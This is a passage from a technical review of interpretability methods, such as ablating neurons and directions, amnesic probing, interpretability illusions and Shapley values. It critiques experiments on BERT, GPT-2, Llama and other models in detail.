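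Part of the effect came from commas. Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, a loss of 36% of the accuracy above chance. Replacing the entire residual stream at each comma with its average over all commas lowered accuracy only slightly more, to 81%. So most of the activity at commas that mattered for this task seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that the model collects the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation after it and later reads it from there. They tested this with short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and the model has to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. They replaced the information that attention heads read from certain words with information from the opposite story, without changing how much attention each word received. Replacing it at the phrases about parties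 lowered the logit margin by 38%, and replacing it only at the punctuation lowered it by 37%. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each phrase, the full stops had 1.15 times the effect of the phrases, up from 0.29 times without the added text. An ablation applied only to emotional words would therefore leave much of the sentiment information in place.

Donnelly and Roegiest retrained a classifier after removing the sentiment neuron from an LSTM, whereas Tigges and colleagues measured a transformer's own answers with its weights unchanged. The gap between the tiny effect of removing the neuron and these losses therefore doesn't show that directions matter more than neurons. A classifier retrained on Pythia's ablated activity might still recover some sentiment. A fair test would ablate selective neurons and a direction in the same model, and measure both effects on the same reviews with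 the same readout.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues wanted to know whether the linguistic properties that probes find in BERT affect the words it predicts. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe to predict it, projected out the probe's directions, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until the probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of that from always guessing the most common class. One round may not be enough because, as in the 100-unit layer, removing one probe's directions can leave plenty of information for the next.

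As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for the last layer, where BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any removal. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Word accuracy, random directions | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
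| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Types of name | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries far better than chance, but removing the information about these boundaries slightly improved BERT's predictions. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by about 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4. A probe's accuracy on a property was therefore not a reliable guide to whether BERT's output step used that property.

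Elazar and colleagues also report a rank correlation of only 0.085 between probe accuracy and importance. This is weak evidence, because with six properties even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been statistically significant. The number of directions removed also varied from 22 to 738, so the drops are not directly comparable as measures of importance.

The control is especially important for grammatical relations. BERT's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and removing this property takes out 738 of them, leaving only 30. Accuracy drops by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowers it by 82. In a second experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid the word, so BERT had to infer it from the context. Accuracy fell to 4.7% whether they removed grammatical relations or random directions, so this result provides no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations in particular.

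The result for phrase boundaries was also less clear when the word was hidden. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Removing phrase-boundary information did more harm in the middle layers than in the last layer. BERT may therefore use this information earlier and no longer need it at the output.

Averages over all words also obscured large differences between types of word. With the word hidden, removing information about broad parts of speech lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to put content words where function words belonged, and in one sentence it replaced "and" with "rotate".

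Belrose and colleagues later repeated the part-of-speech experiment on single layers of BERT. Twenty rounds of probe removal deleted 360 dimensions, yet probes could still do better than guessing. The damage was greatest at layer 6. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 11, where Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect after subtracting the loss caused by removing random directions. Removing hundreds of dimensions can therefore change which layer appears to matter most.

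### Clarifying questions in Llama

Removing a direction can also show whether it matters for what a model does, as well as for which word it predicts. *From Behavior to Mechanism* calls a response "derailed" if the model asks for clarification instead of carrying out the request. Llama-3.3-70B did this on 42 of 100 requests whose framing mildly conflicts with common values, such as one for a message with an unkind premise.

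The direction was the average activity for the derailed requests minus the average for the other requests, measured in layer 40 at the last position before the response. The study fitted it on half of the requests and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the direction did not depend heavily on which half it was fitted on.

Subtracting the direction at every layer more than halved the number of derailed responses. In the first half of the requests, 14 responses stopped being derailed and two became derailed (p = 0.004). In the second half, 18 stopped being derailed and none became derailed. Subtracting a random direction made little difference to the number of derailed responses, although it changed the wording of most answers. The experiment used only one random direction per half, so it can't show how much the effects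 of random directions vary.

Adding the direction to the activity at layer 40 raised the rate of derailed responses from 40% to 86%, and subtracting a fixed amount of it lowered the rate to zero. With the ablation result, this is good evidence that the direction influences whether Llama asks for clarification.

It is less certain what the direction represents. A probe on Llama's activity predicted derailed responses with 87% accuracy, adjusted for the unequal numbers of derailed and other responses. But a probe on a much smaller model that had generated none of these responses reached 72%, probably because ambiguous requests are more likely to lead to a question. The direction may therefore partly encode how ambiguous the request is, and removing it could make Llama generate fewer questions by making it process requests as if they were clearer.

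## How removing a direction can mislead

Removing a concept's direction can leave the output unchanged even though the model uses the concept (a false negative), or change the output even though the model doesn't use it (a false positive). Both errors can occur even when the projection works as intended.

### Directions that miss part of the concept

Suppose a layer stores a quantity s, which is either +1 or −1, along two directions at right angles to each other, u₁ and u₂:

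h = s(u₁ + u₂)

Suppose an activation vector is h = s u₁ + s u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are orthogonal unit vectors, and the readout uses only the component along u₂. The component along u₁ equals s, so it predicts s perfectly, but projecting out u₁ leaves s u₂ and the output doesn't change. A researcher who removed only u₁ would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use s. Removing v = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 instead avoids this mistake, because h·v = √2 s and subtracting √2 s v from h leaves the zero vector.

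The difference of class means would find this sum, because the means differ along both directions. A probe might not find it if u₁ is much less noisy than u₂. The probe would then rely almost entirely on u₁, as it would on the selective units in the 100-unit layer, and projecting out its weights would leave nearly all of the signal along u₂.

Looking for a direction in too small a part of the network can have the same result. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, studied how GPT-2 small represents which of two names comes first in a sentence. They took pairs of sentences with the names in opposite orders and swapped the component along a fitted direction between the two sentences. The model never gave the answer expected after the swap when they fitted the direction to any single attention head in layer 8, but it did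 about 48% of the time when they fitted it to the combined output of all the heads in that layer.

Linear methods can also miss a direction that encodes a concept non-linearly. Suppose the activity x along some direction is 0 when a concept is absent, and either +1 or −1, equally often, when it is present. The average is zero in both cases, so the difference of means is zero and a linear probe finds nothing. A later layer can still detect the concept with two neurons, because max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. Projecting out the direction would remove the concept, but the researcher can't find that direction with linear methods.

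Removing one direction may also not be enough to remove a concept with more than two classes. If a network represents the four seasons as the corners of a square, with winter opposite summer, removing the direction from winter to summer leaves spring and autumn as far apart as before. A test on only spring and autumn would show no damage. Even when ablation removes everything the readout uses, later layers can compensate and hide part of the effect, as they can when units are removed.

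### Overlap with other concepts

False positives often arise because removing one concept's direction removes part of another's. Let r be the direction of a second concept, also of length one, and let c be its cosine similarity with v. Projecting out v turns r into r − c v, which has a squared length of 1 − c², so the removal takes away a share c² of r's squared length. This share is 25% at a cosine of 0.5, exceeds half above about 0.71, and reaches 81% at 0.9.

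A direction found for one concept may also encode a second. If the model relies on the second concept, removing the direction may change its output even if the model never uses the first. For example, the direction for clarifying questions in Llama may partly encode how ambiguous a request is.

The data can create an overlap even if the network represents the two concepts separately. If most of the positive film reviews in a sample are about comedies, the difference between the average activity for positive and negative reviews will reflect genre as well as sentiment. Any method that makes these averages equal, including LEACE, then has to remove some information about genre.

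### Classifiers that never used the concept

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can pick up features of the model's task even when those features don't improve the probe's accuracy. The proof covers probes trained to maximise the margin between two classes, which standard training tends towards when the classes are separable.

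In a small example of why this happens, one unit holds a concept feature p, whose sign gives the concept label, and another holds a task feature t, whose sign gives the task label. The probe's training inputs (p, t) are (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, −1) and the same three pairs with both signs reversed.

A probe that uses only p classifies the concept perfectly, and the nearest inputs lie at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights p and t equally is also perfect, but its nearest inputs lie at a distance of 1.41. Training for the widest margin therefore produces the second probe. Projecting out its direction subtracts the average of p and t from both units.

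| Input (p, t) | After the removal | Answer of a classifier that reads only t |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | Tie |
| (2, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | Wrong |
| (3, −1) | (2, −2) | Right |

The removal lowers the task classifier's accuracy, even though the classifier never used the concept. Its unit now holds (t − p)/2, so its answers now also depend on the concept. A new probe could still recover the concept label for the second and third inputs. Removing that probe's direction as well would leave nothing, because the layer has only two dimensions.

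Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in text classifiers trained on three real datasets and a synthetic one. In one real dataset, the task was to say whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". They trained each classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help it predict the label. They then repeatedly removed probe directions for the concept, as Elazar and colleagues had done in amnesic probing, while keeping the classifier's weights fixed.

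On the contradiction task, accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and task labels were correlated in the data used for the removal. On two tasks with tweets, it fell below 60%. Under amnesic probing, these losses would count as evidence that the classifiers had used the concept. Comparing them with the effect of removing random directions wouldn't correct the mistake, because random directions don't target the task features.

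Stopping early didn't solve the problem either. In the synthetic data, the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length. When the two labels matched for 80% of sentences, the classifier's accuracy began to drop at about the seventh removal. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before any removal.

Before treating a fall in accuracy as evidence that a model uses a concept, researchers need to rule out damage from the removal itself. The results don't mean that every amnesic probing result is a false positive. Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did no damage, for example, so the method can return a null result. One precaution is to fit the direction on data in which the concept and the task labels are uncorrelated. On the contradiction task, the classifier stayed above chance only when this was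 done. In the synthetic data, accuracy eventually fell to chance even without a correlation, so balanced data doesn't make an unlimited number of removals safe. Kumar and colleagues also recommend running the removal on a classifier known not to use the concept. If that classifier gets worse too, the removal method is at fault.

### Why random directions are a weak control

The usual control for removing a direction is to remove a random one. In a space of d dimensions, the squared cosines between any fixed direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random direction is equally likely to point anywhere, so its expected squared cosine with the fixed direction is 1/d. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, removing a random direction therefore takes away, on average, about 0.02% of the squared length of the activity and the same share of any concept's direction.

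Removing almost any direction along which the activity varies a lot would do more damage than removing a random one. The control therefore shows that the chosen direction isn't arbitrary, but not that its effect comes from the concept. *From Behavior to Mechanism* describes its random direction for Llama as having equal norm, or length, but length makes no difference to a projection, which depends only on where the vector points. The control needs to match the amount of activity that the removal subtracts.

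Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, used stricter controls in Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with a 5,120-dimensional residual stream. The model read a passage and a table that assigned a letter to each of four languages, and had to give the letter for the passage's language. Mazaheri replaced the residual stream at layer 39, near the end of the prompt, with activity from a prompt whose passage was in another language. The model then often gave the letter that the original prompt's table assigned to that other language. It chose this letter 30 to 40 percentage points more often than it chose each of the remaining wrong letters on average, depending on how Mazaheri paired the prompts.

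To test whether this effect depended on a direction for the new language, Mazaheri projected that direction out of the transplanted activity. Mazaheri computed the direction by combining the average linear effect of layer 39 on the final layer with the output weights for the language's name. The table shows how far the rate of the new letter fell, in percentage points, as a range over three ways of pairing 150 prompts.

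| Direction removed | Length of activity removed | Fall in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| The new language | 13.63 | 11.3 to 19.3 |
| The new language, made orthogonal to 19 others | 9.50 | 12.7 to 21.3 |
| Random, rescaled to remove the same length | 13.63 | −1.3 to 0.7 |
| Rival languages, average | 9.6 | −1.7 to 1.5 |
| Rival languages, worst of 20 | not given | 1.4 to 4.2 |

The rescaled random direction shows that a disturbance of the same size isn't enough to produce the effect. It tests the size of the change rather than the loss of information, because it is no longer a plain projection. The activity's component along a random direction is normally far smaller than its component along a chosen one, so subtracting a fixed length of 13.63 can overshoot zero and add a component of the opposite sign.

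Removing the rival languages' directions tests whether removing any language's direction would have the same effect. Doing so subtracted less activity than removing the new language's direction, so the amount of activity removed could explain the difference in effect. Mazaheri's orthogonal version controls for this. It is the new language's direction minus the part that lies in the space spanned by the other 19, so it has a cosine of zero with each of them. Removing it subtracted about as much activity as removing a rival's direction, but still lowered the rate by at least 12.7 points.

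Mazaheri justifies this control by saying that the 20 directions have an average cosine of 0.50 with each other, so removing one "also strips most of every other". But by the c² formula, when two directions have a cosine of 0.50, removing one takes away only 25% of the other's squared length. The average of c² could be higher if the cosines vary, but they would have to vary implausibly widely to push it above half.

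The statement may be closer to the truth if it refers to the activity in this experiment rather than the directions. The activity's component averaged 13.63 along the new language's direction and 9.6 along a rival's. If the two components have the same sign and the directions have a cosine of 0.5, removing the first subtracts 13.63 × 0.5 = 6.8 from the second, or 71% of it. Most of what looked like a rival language in this activity would then have been overlap with the new one. Orthogonalising is worthwhile under either reading. If every pair of directions had a cosine of exactly 0.5, the other 19 together would account for 47.5% of the squared length of the new language's direction.

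Two further results make general damage an unlikely explanation. Removing a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the component lowered the rate by 6.2, 12.5, 15.0 and 18.8 points respectively, while the controls stayed flat at every amount. The model also returned to the right letter for its own passage more often after the removal, whereas damage would normally make it less accurate.

Removing the direction eliminated only 19% to 46% of the choices of the new letter across layers 39 and 42, and Mazaheri didn't identify what accounted for the rest. The experiment covers one model and one task, and Mazaheri chose layer 39 after looking at results from the same task. But the effect held up on 55 pairs that weren't used to choose the layer, where the rate fell by 21.8 points.

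### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

These controls don't rule out that an intervention creates an effect the intact network doesn't have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers swap the component along a direction between two inputs. Their simplest example is a network that takes in a number x and returns it unchanged. Its three hidden units have the activity

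h = (x, 0, x)

and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x. The first unit varies with x, but the output ignores it. The second unit would affect the output, but it is always zero. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction disconnected and the second unit's dormant. Only the third unit passes x on to the output.

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two units. With x = 1, the activity is (1, 0, 1) and its component along v is 1/√2. With x = 5, the component is 5/√2. Giving the x = 1 input the component from x = 5 means adding 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0). The activity becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

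The swap makes the network respond as if x were 5, although the third unit still holds 1. The disconnected unit determines the size of the change, and the dormant unit passes it to the output. Swapping either unit alone would have no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used the task with Mary and John that Wang and colleagues had studied, and swapped activity between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the activity of the 3,072 neurons of feed-forward layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. The feed-forward layer's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activity can't affect anything later. The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit margin. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name had the higher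 logit on average after the swap.

| Activity swapped | Reduction in margin | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Feed-forward direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All neurons in the feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
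| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

No part of the residual stream is ignored by every later component, so "disconnected" here means ignored by the three main name-mover heads. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole stream had a similar effect. The feed-forward direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole layer slightly helped the model.

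Makelov and colleagues' best evidence that the feed-forward direction is misleading comes from replacing that layer's weights with random numbers. They still found a direction in it that changed the model's answers, with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence of what the layer learned. They argue that similar directions probably exist in every feed-forward layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

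### Whether the effect is an illusion

Wu and colleagues accept that these directions exist but object to calling them illusions. Their most persuasive argument is that one can describe the three-unit network differently. Let a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The output is then √2a − √2b + h₃, which for ordinary inputs equals x − x + x. In this description, a carries x to the output and b cancels it. The swap changes a but not b, so it breaks the cancellation. We can't tell from linear algebra alone which description is right.

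Makelov and colleagues concede this, and also that nobody has a satisfactory definition of the true mechanism. They prefer the description in which the feed-forward layer isn't involved, because they judge it implausible that so many layers contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly. Components of transformers do often oppose each other, but a direction is also easy to find in random weights, which supports their view for this layer.

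Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects directions that everyone considers genuine. They apply it to the third unit of the small network, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the part of the unit's direction parallel to them is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the full direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but swapping along the parallel part changes it only to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect.

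That result depends on the vector's length, which is 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define swaps using vectors of length one, and rescaling this vector to length one restores the full effect. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling but expect it to make the apparent illusion larger, which is inconsistent with the arithmetic. The test still can't identify the misleading direction in this network, because after rescaling that direction passes too. The network has only one output, so every direction that can affect it has the same connected part. The test is more informative for GPT-2's feed-forward layer, whose output has 768 dimensions.

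Wu and colleagues also object to the size and generality of the effects. They regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, given that the model answers over 90% of these questions correctly. They point out that halving a margin can mean as little as lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average margin in this task was about 3.5 logits, so a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds for the right name from about 33 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect even though few answers change.

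The critics have a stronger case against a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed a model's output about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may not work for any other facts. In the experiment with names, they tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

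### Dormant pathways in plain removal

The same problem can arise when a researcher only removes a direction. Projecting v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 out of the small network's activity (x, 0, x) gives (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output becomes 2 × (−x/2) + x = 0 for every x. The direction looks essential, even though the third unit still holds x and zeroing either or both of the first two units leaves the output at x.

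The risk depends on how the researcher finds the direction. A search for the direction with the largest effect on the output tends to find a mix of a disconnected direction and a dormant one, because mixing them increases the effect. The difference of class means leaves out a dormant unit if its average is the same in both classes, because it gives that unit no weight.

A probe can give weight to a unit that doesn't carry the signal if that unit helps to cancel noise. Suppose one unit has activity s + n, where s is the signal and n is noise, and another has only n. A probe can recover s exactly by subtracting the second unit from the first. Projecting out the probe's direction, (1, −1)/√2, leaves both units at s/2 + n, so the second unit now contains some of the signal. LEACE would also use the difference between the units, but would subtract it only from the first, leaving n in both.

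Where the researcher removes the direction matters too. Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream, because it carries everything passed from one layer to the next at a given word, and later components can read all of its dimensions. Most of the direction removals described so far in language models took place there, so the feed-forward result doesn't directly undermine them.

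In feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues also studied an intervention closer to removal. They subtracted (h·v)v from the activity h, as in a projection, but let v have any length. In layers 20 to 35, this closely reproduced the effect of a standard method for editing facts in a model's weights. When they dropped the disconnected part of v, the edits almost completely stopped working. If v is longer than 1, the intervention subtracts more than the activity's component along v. A length of 2, for example, turns a component of 1 into −3, so the intervention can push the model towards a new answer as well as remove information.

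Even an ordinary projection can produce activity that the network never has on real inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a unit, direction or larger circuit a "hidden pathway" if it is inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but influences behaviour after an intervention. In the three-unit layer used earlier, removing a direction changed an inactive unit's activity from 0 to −2. If later layers respond to that unit, some of the damage may come from the new value rather than the missing concept. The paper notes that activity outside the natural range can also be harmless, so an unusual value doesn't by itself invalidate a result.

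A researcher can check for this by splitting v into the part that the next computation uses and the part it doesn't, then removing each separately. If removing v has a large effect but removing either part alone has little, the effect probably comes from the combination. She can also replace the whole component's activity with its average. If the model then behaves normally, it doesn't need the component for the task, even if removing the single direction does a lot of damage.

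## What each pattern of results supports

Suppose a researcher ablates the units in a language model that respond most strongly to plural subjects, and the model still chooses correctly between "is" and "are". She can conclude from this that the model doesn't use these units only if five premises are true, and she can test each of them.

| Premise | Test |
|---|---|
| The units signal whether the subject is plural. | Measure their selectivity on new sentences that vary in length, format and wording. |
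| The ablation removed that signal. | Check that a probe can't recover it from the ablated units at any word. |
| The score would show a loss. | Measure the logit margin, and check that ablating something known to matter lowers the score. |
| Nothing else supplies the information. | Remove other units along with these, and hold later components at their original values. |
| The behaviour did not change. | Use enough sentences to rule out a loss large enough to matter. |

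In this example, the premises can't all be true. Choosing reliably between "is" and "are" requires information about whether the subject is plural, so if the ablation removed the units' signal and accuracy stayed high, that information must have reached the output some other way. The argument can only succeed for information that the model could do without, such as the topic of the sentence.

The premise that nothing else supplies the information fails most easily, because redundancy and self-repair are both common and ablating one set of units can't rule out either. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this premise for a circuit, a set of components and connections that produce a behaviour. In each of four models, the researchers found the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85 for faithfulness, a measure of how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's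 behaviour. They then removed that circuit and repeated the search on the rest of the model, but found almost nothing. This is evidence against a compact backup circuit, but the researchers acknowledge that the search could have missed a backup spread over many more connections.

### Necessity, sufficiency and contribution

A set of units is necessary for an output if removing the set changes the output. It is sufficient if the output stays the same when only that set remains. A unit's contribution is the share of the output credited to it, which requires a rule for dividing credit between units that work together.

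The Shapley value is one such rule. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that unit is added, taken over every order in which the units could be added to an empty network. For example, two units, A and B, might each have activity 1 when present and 0 when removed. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is active, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are. An adder here outputs half their sum.

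| Gate | Output with both | Output without A | Output without either | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Adder | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the OR gate, neither unit is necessary, but each is sufficient and the pair is necessary. Whichever unit is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second changes nothing, so each unit's average effect over the two orders, its Shapley value, is 1/2. In the AND gate, each unit is necessary and neither is sufficient, but the Shapley values are the same because the unit added second raises the output from 0 to 1. Shapley values can therefore identify units that single ablations miss, but they don't show whether two units are backups for each other or are both needed.

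Restoring activity can distinguish an OR gate from an AND gate. When both inputs are wrong, correcting just one repairs the output of an OR gate but not of an AND gate. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined removal and restoration to sort the connections GPT-2 small uses in the task with Mary and John. They classed a connection as part of an OR gate if only restoration revealed it, an AND gate if only removal did, and an adder if both did.

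They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, but the sorting nearly guarantees that result. The roles of the connected components, as labelled by Wang and colleagues, are more informative. OR gates almost always received connections from components with the same role, while AND gates typically combined different roles, as one would expect if the OR gates contain backups. However, the sorting depends on how many connections each test keeps, and a mismatch in those numbers can put adders in the wrong group.

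### Causes that single ablations miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) relates these problems to philosophical work on causation. In one standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time implies that neither broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Similarly, two neurons in a network could each push a later neuron close to its maximum, so removing only one would barely change the later neuron's activation.

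In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it only if hers had missed. Mueller classes the backup heads in GPT-2 small as preemption. Researchers who know the active cause can remove it and see what takes over. With overdetermination they have no single active cause to start from, and the number of possible sets of units grows exponentially with the number of units. Mueller recommends searching over sets step by step, using more varied inputs, and injecting high activity into inactive units as well as ablating active ones.

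Mueller also acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same answer, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them should measurably change the margin even if accuracy hardly changes, as in the hypothetical layer of 100 units.

Single ablations can also hide a chain of effects. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. In the same way, ablating a unit can leave the answer unchanged even if that unit strongly affects a later unit that matters for the answer.

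Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backups by ablating each candidate u twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set S:

growth(u) = effect of removing u without S − effect of removing u with S present

The effect is the average squared change in the logits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each word. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based only on those quantities can distinguish them, but the growth score can.

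In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers together with the eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The growth score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, the growth score did so only 40% of the time, so the result depends on which heads they removed. But Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by ablating the same name movers, so some agreement between the two methods is expected.

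In the invented layer, every unit's growth score would be zero, because each unit has the same effect on a weighted sum whether or not the others are present. A positive score therefore indicates an interaction between units, such as a backup taking over. Spreading information over many units would not produce a positive score by itself.

The same reasoning applies when researchers find several circuits for one task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that the model may contain alternative circuits, or the search may have selected different parts of the same circuit. Ablating several of the circuits together would help decide between these explanations.

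### Shapley values for an image classifier

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied Shapley values to Inception-v3, a convolutional network with 17,216 filters before its output layer. For filter i, they wanted the average over all orders of

V(P and i) − V(P)

where P is the set of filters that come before i in the order, and V is the network's accuracy when only the listed filters work normally. They replaced the output of every other filter with its mean.

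Calculating this for every order is impossible, so Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders. They stopped removing filters in an order once accuracy had collapsed, and concentrated on filters that might belong in the top 100. The calculation still took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. They report a total of about 45 million forward passes, but their 3,000 iterations, mostly with fewer than 1,500 removals each, would give at most about 4.5 million.

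Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference, so the network depended heavily on a few of its units. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that mattered for particular classes, such as zebras. In the four classes they present, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values did more damage than removing the filters that had done the most damage when removed one at a time.

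Their method gives less credit to backups than the two-unit OR gate suggests. They found that removing about 10% of the filters at random was enough to break Inception-v3. Suppose a network works normally until it loses 10% of its filters, then fails completely. If the filters are removed in random order, an essential filter is among the first 10% removed, and so shows its effect, in 10% of orders. A filter with an exact copy shows its effect only if both are among the first 10% and the copy goes first, which happens in 0.5% of orders. It therefore gets one twentieth of the credit an essential filter would get, rather than the half that the OR gate suggests. A low Shapley value in a large network is still weak evidence that a unit has no role.

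### Reading the three tests together

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers often assume a property of a single neuron matters to the network without testing whether it does. They recommend stating in advance which results would support a hypothesis and which would count against it. The table below does this for the three ablation tests. "Large" means a clear loss on a score with room to fall, and "small" means no clear loss.

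| Selective units | Matched random units | Direction | Possible explanations | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Small | The output doesn't depend on the concept; other activity makes up for the loss; the direction misses part of the concept | Replace the whole layer's activity with its average. If that does damage, remove more directions and hold later components fixed |
| Small | Small | Large | Many units share the information; removing the direction damages other information or activates a dormant pathway | Remove directions for rival concepts, matched for the activity removed. Ablate more units in order of their weight in the direction |
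| Large | Small | Large | The selective units carry much of the concept; they do general work that removing the direction also disrupts | Test unrelated tasks. Remove separately the parts of the direction that lie in the selective units and in the others |
| Large | Small | Small | The selective units matter for something else; the direction misses the concept | Test unrelated tasks. Fit the direction again using its effect on the output |
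| Large | Large | Either | The sets are too big; the layer is fragile | Ablate smaller sets and plot the loss against set size |
| Small | Large | Either | The readout relies more on less selective units; some random sets contain a few crucial units | Report each random set separately and draw many more |

When ablating the direction has a large effect but ablating the most selective units does not, the most natural explanation is that the information is spread across many units, but the researcher still has to rule out the alternatives.

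### Comparing units with directions fairly

The comparison between selective units and a direction usually favours the direction. A direction over 100 units has 99 adjustable weights once its length is fixed, and researchers fit all of them to labelled examples. They typically choose units by ranking them on one score and taking the top few. However, the units have an advantage in that ablating five of them removes five dimensions, while ablating a direction removes one.

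The two ablations can also remove different amounts of activity. In the invented layer, the average squared activity of all 100 units totals 108.6. Ablating the five selective units removes 5.05 of this, while projecting out the direction g removes 14.2. Ablating nine weakly tuned units as well raises the first figure to 14.9, about the same as for the direction. But with equal readout weights, that still leaves a signal of 25.8 out of 33.5, compared with zero after removing the direction. Projecting out the direction removes more of the signal because its weights match how the signal is spread across the units, not because it removes more activity.

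With the reliability weights, ablating the selective units damages the signal almost as much as projecting out g. The advantage of ablating a direction therefore depends on the network as well as on the fitting.

A fairer experiment would use the same labelled examples and the same criterion to choose both the units and the direction, then test both on new examples. A difference of class means should be compared with units ranked by their difference in average activity, and a direction found by searching for the largest effect on the output should be compared with units chosen by attribution. If that second direction were compared with selective units instead, a difference in results could come from removing a direction rather than single units, or from using the output to choose what to remove. The speckle study showed how much the use of the output can matter even in a comparison of neurons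 alone. Fitting a direction to shuffled labels would also control for the flexibility of the fit.

### Sparse circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested what neurons chosen by attribution can do. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches a verb to its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences per template to choose the neurons and 40 new pairs for testing.

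They ranked neurons by attribution, calculating the gradient in two ways. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps between a neuron's activity on the singular sentence and on the plural one. RelP calculates the gradient on a version of the model in which linear approximations replace the non-linear parts and give the same output on that sentence.

Arora and colleagues then took the highest-ranked neurons as the circuit and ran two tests on the original model. For faithfulness, they set all other neurons to their average activity and measured how much of the logit margin remained. For completeness, they did the same to the neurons in the circuit and left the rest alone. Both scores use the scale

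(margin after ablation − margin with all neurons ablated) / (intact margin − margin with all neurons ablated)

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness, because it is sufficient, and 0 for completeness, because nothing outside it can replace it.

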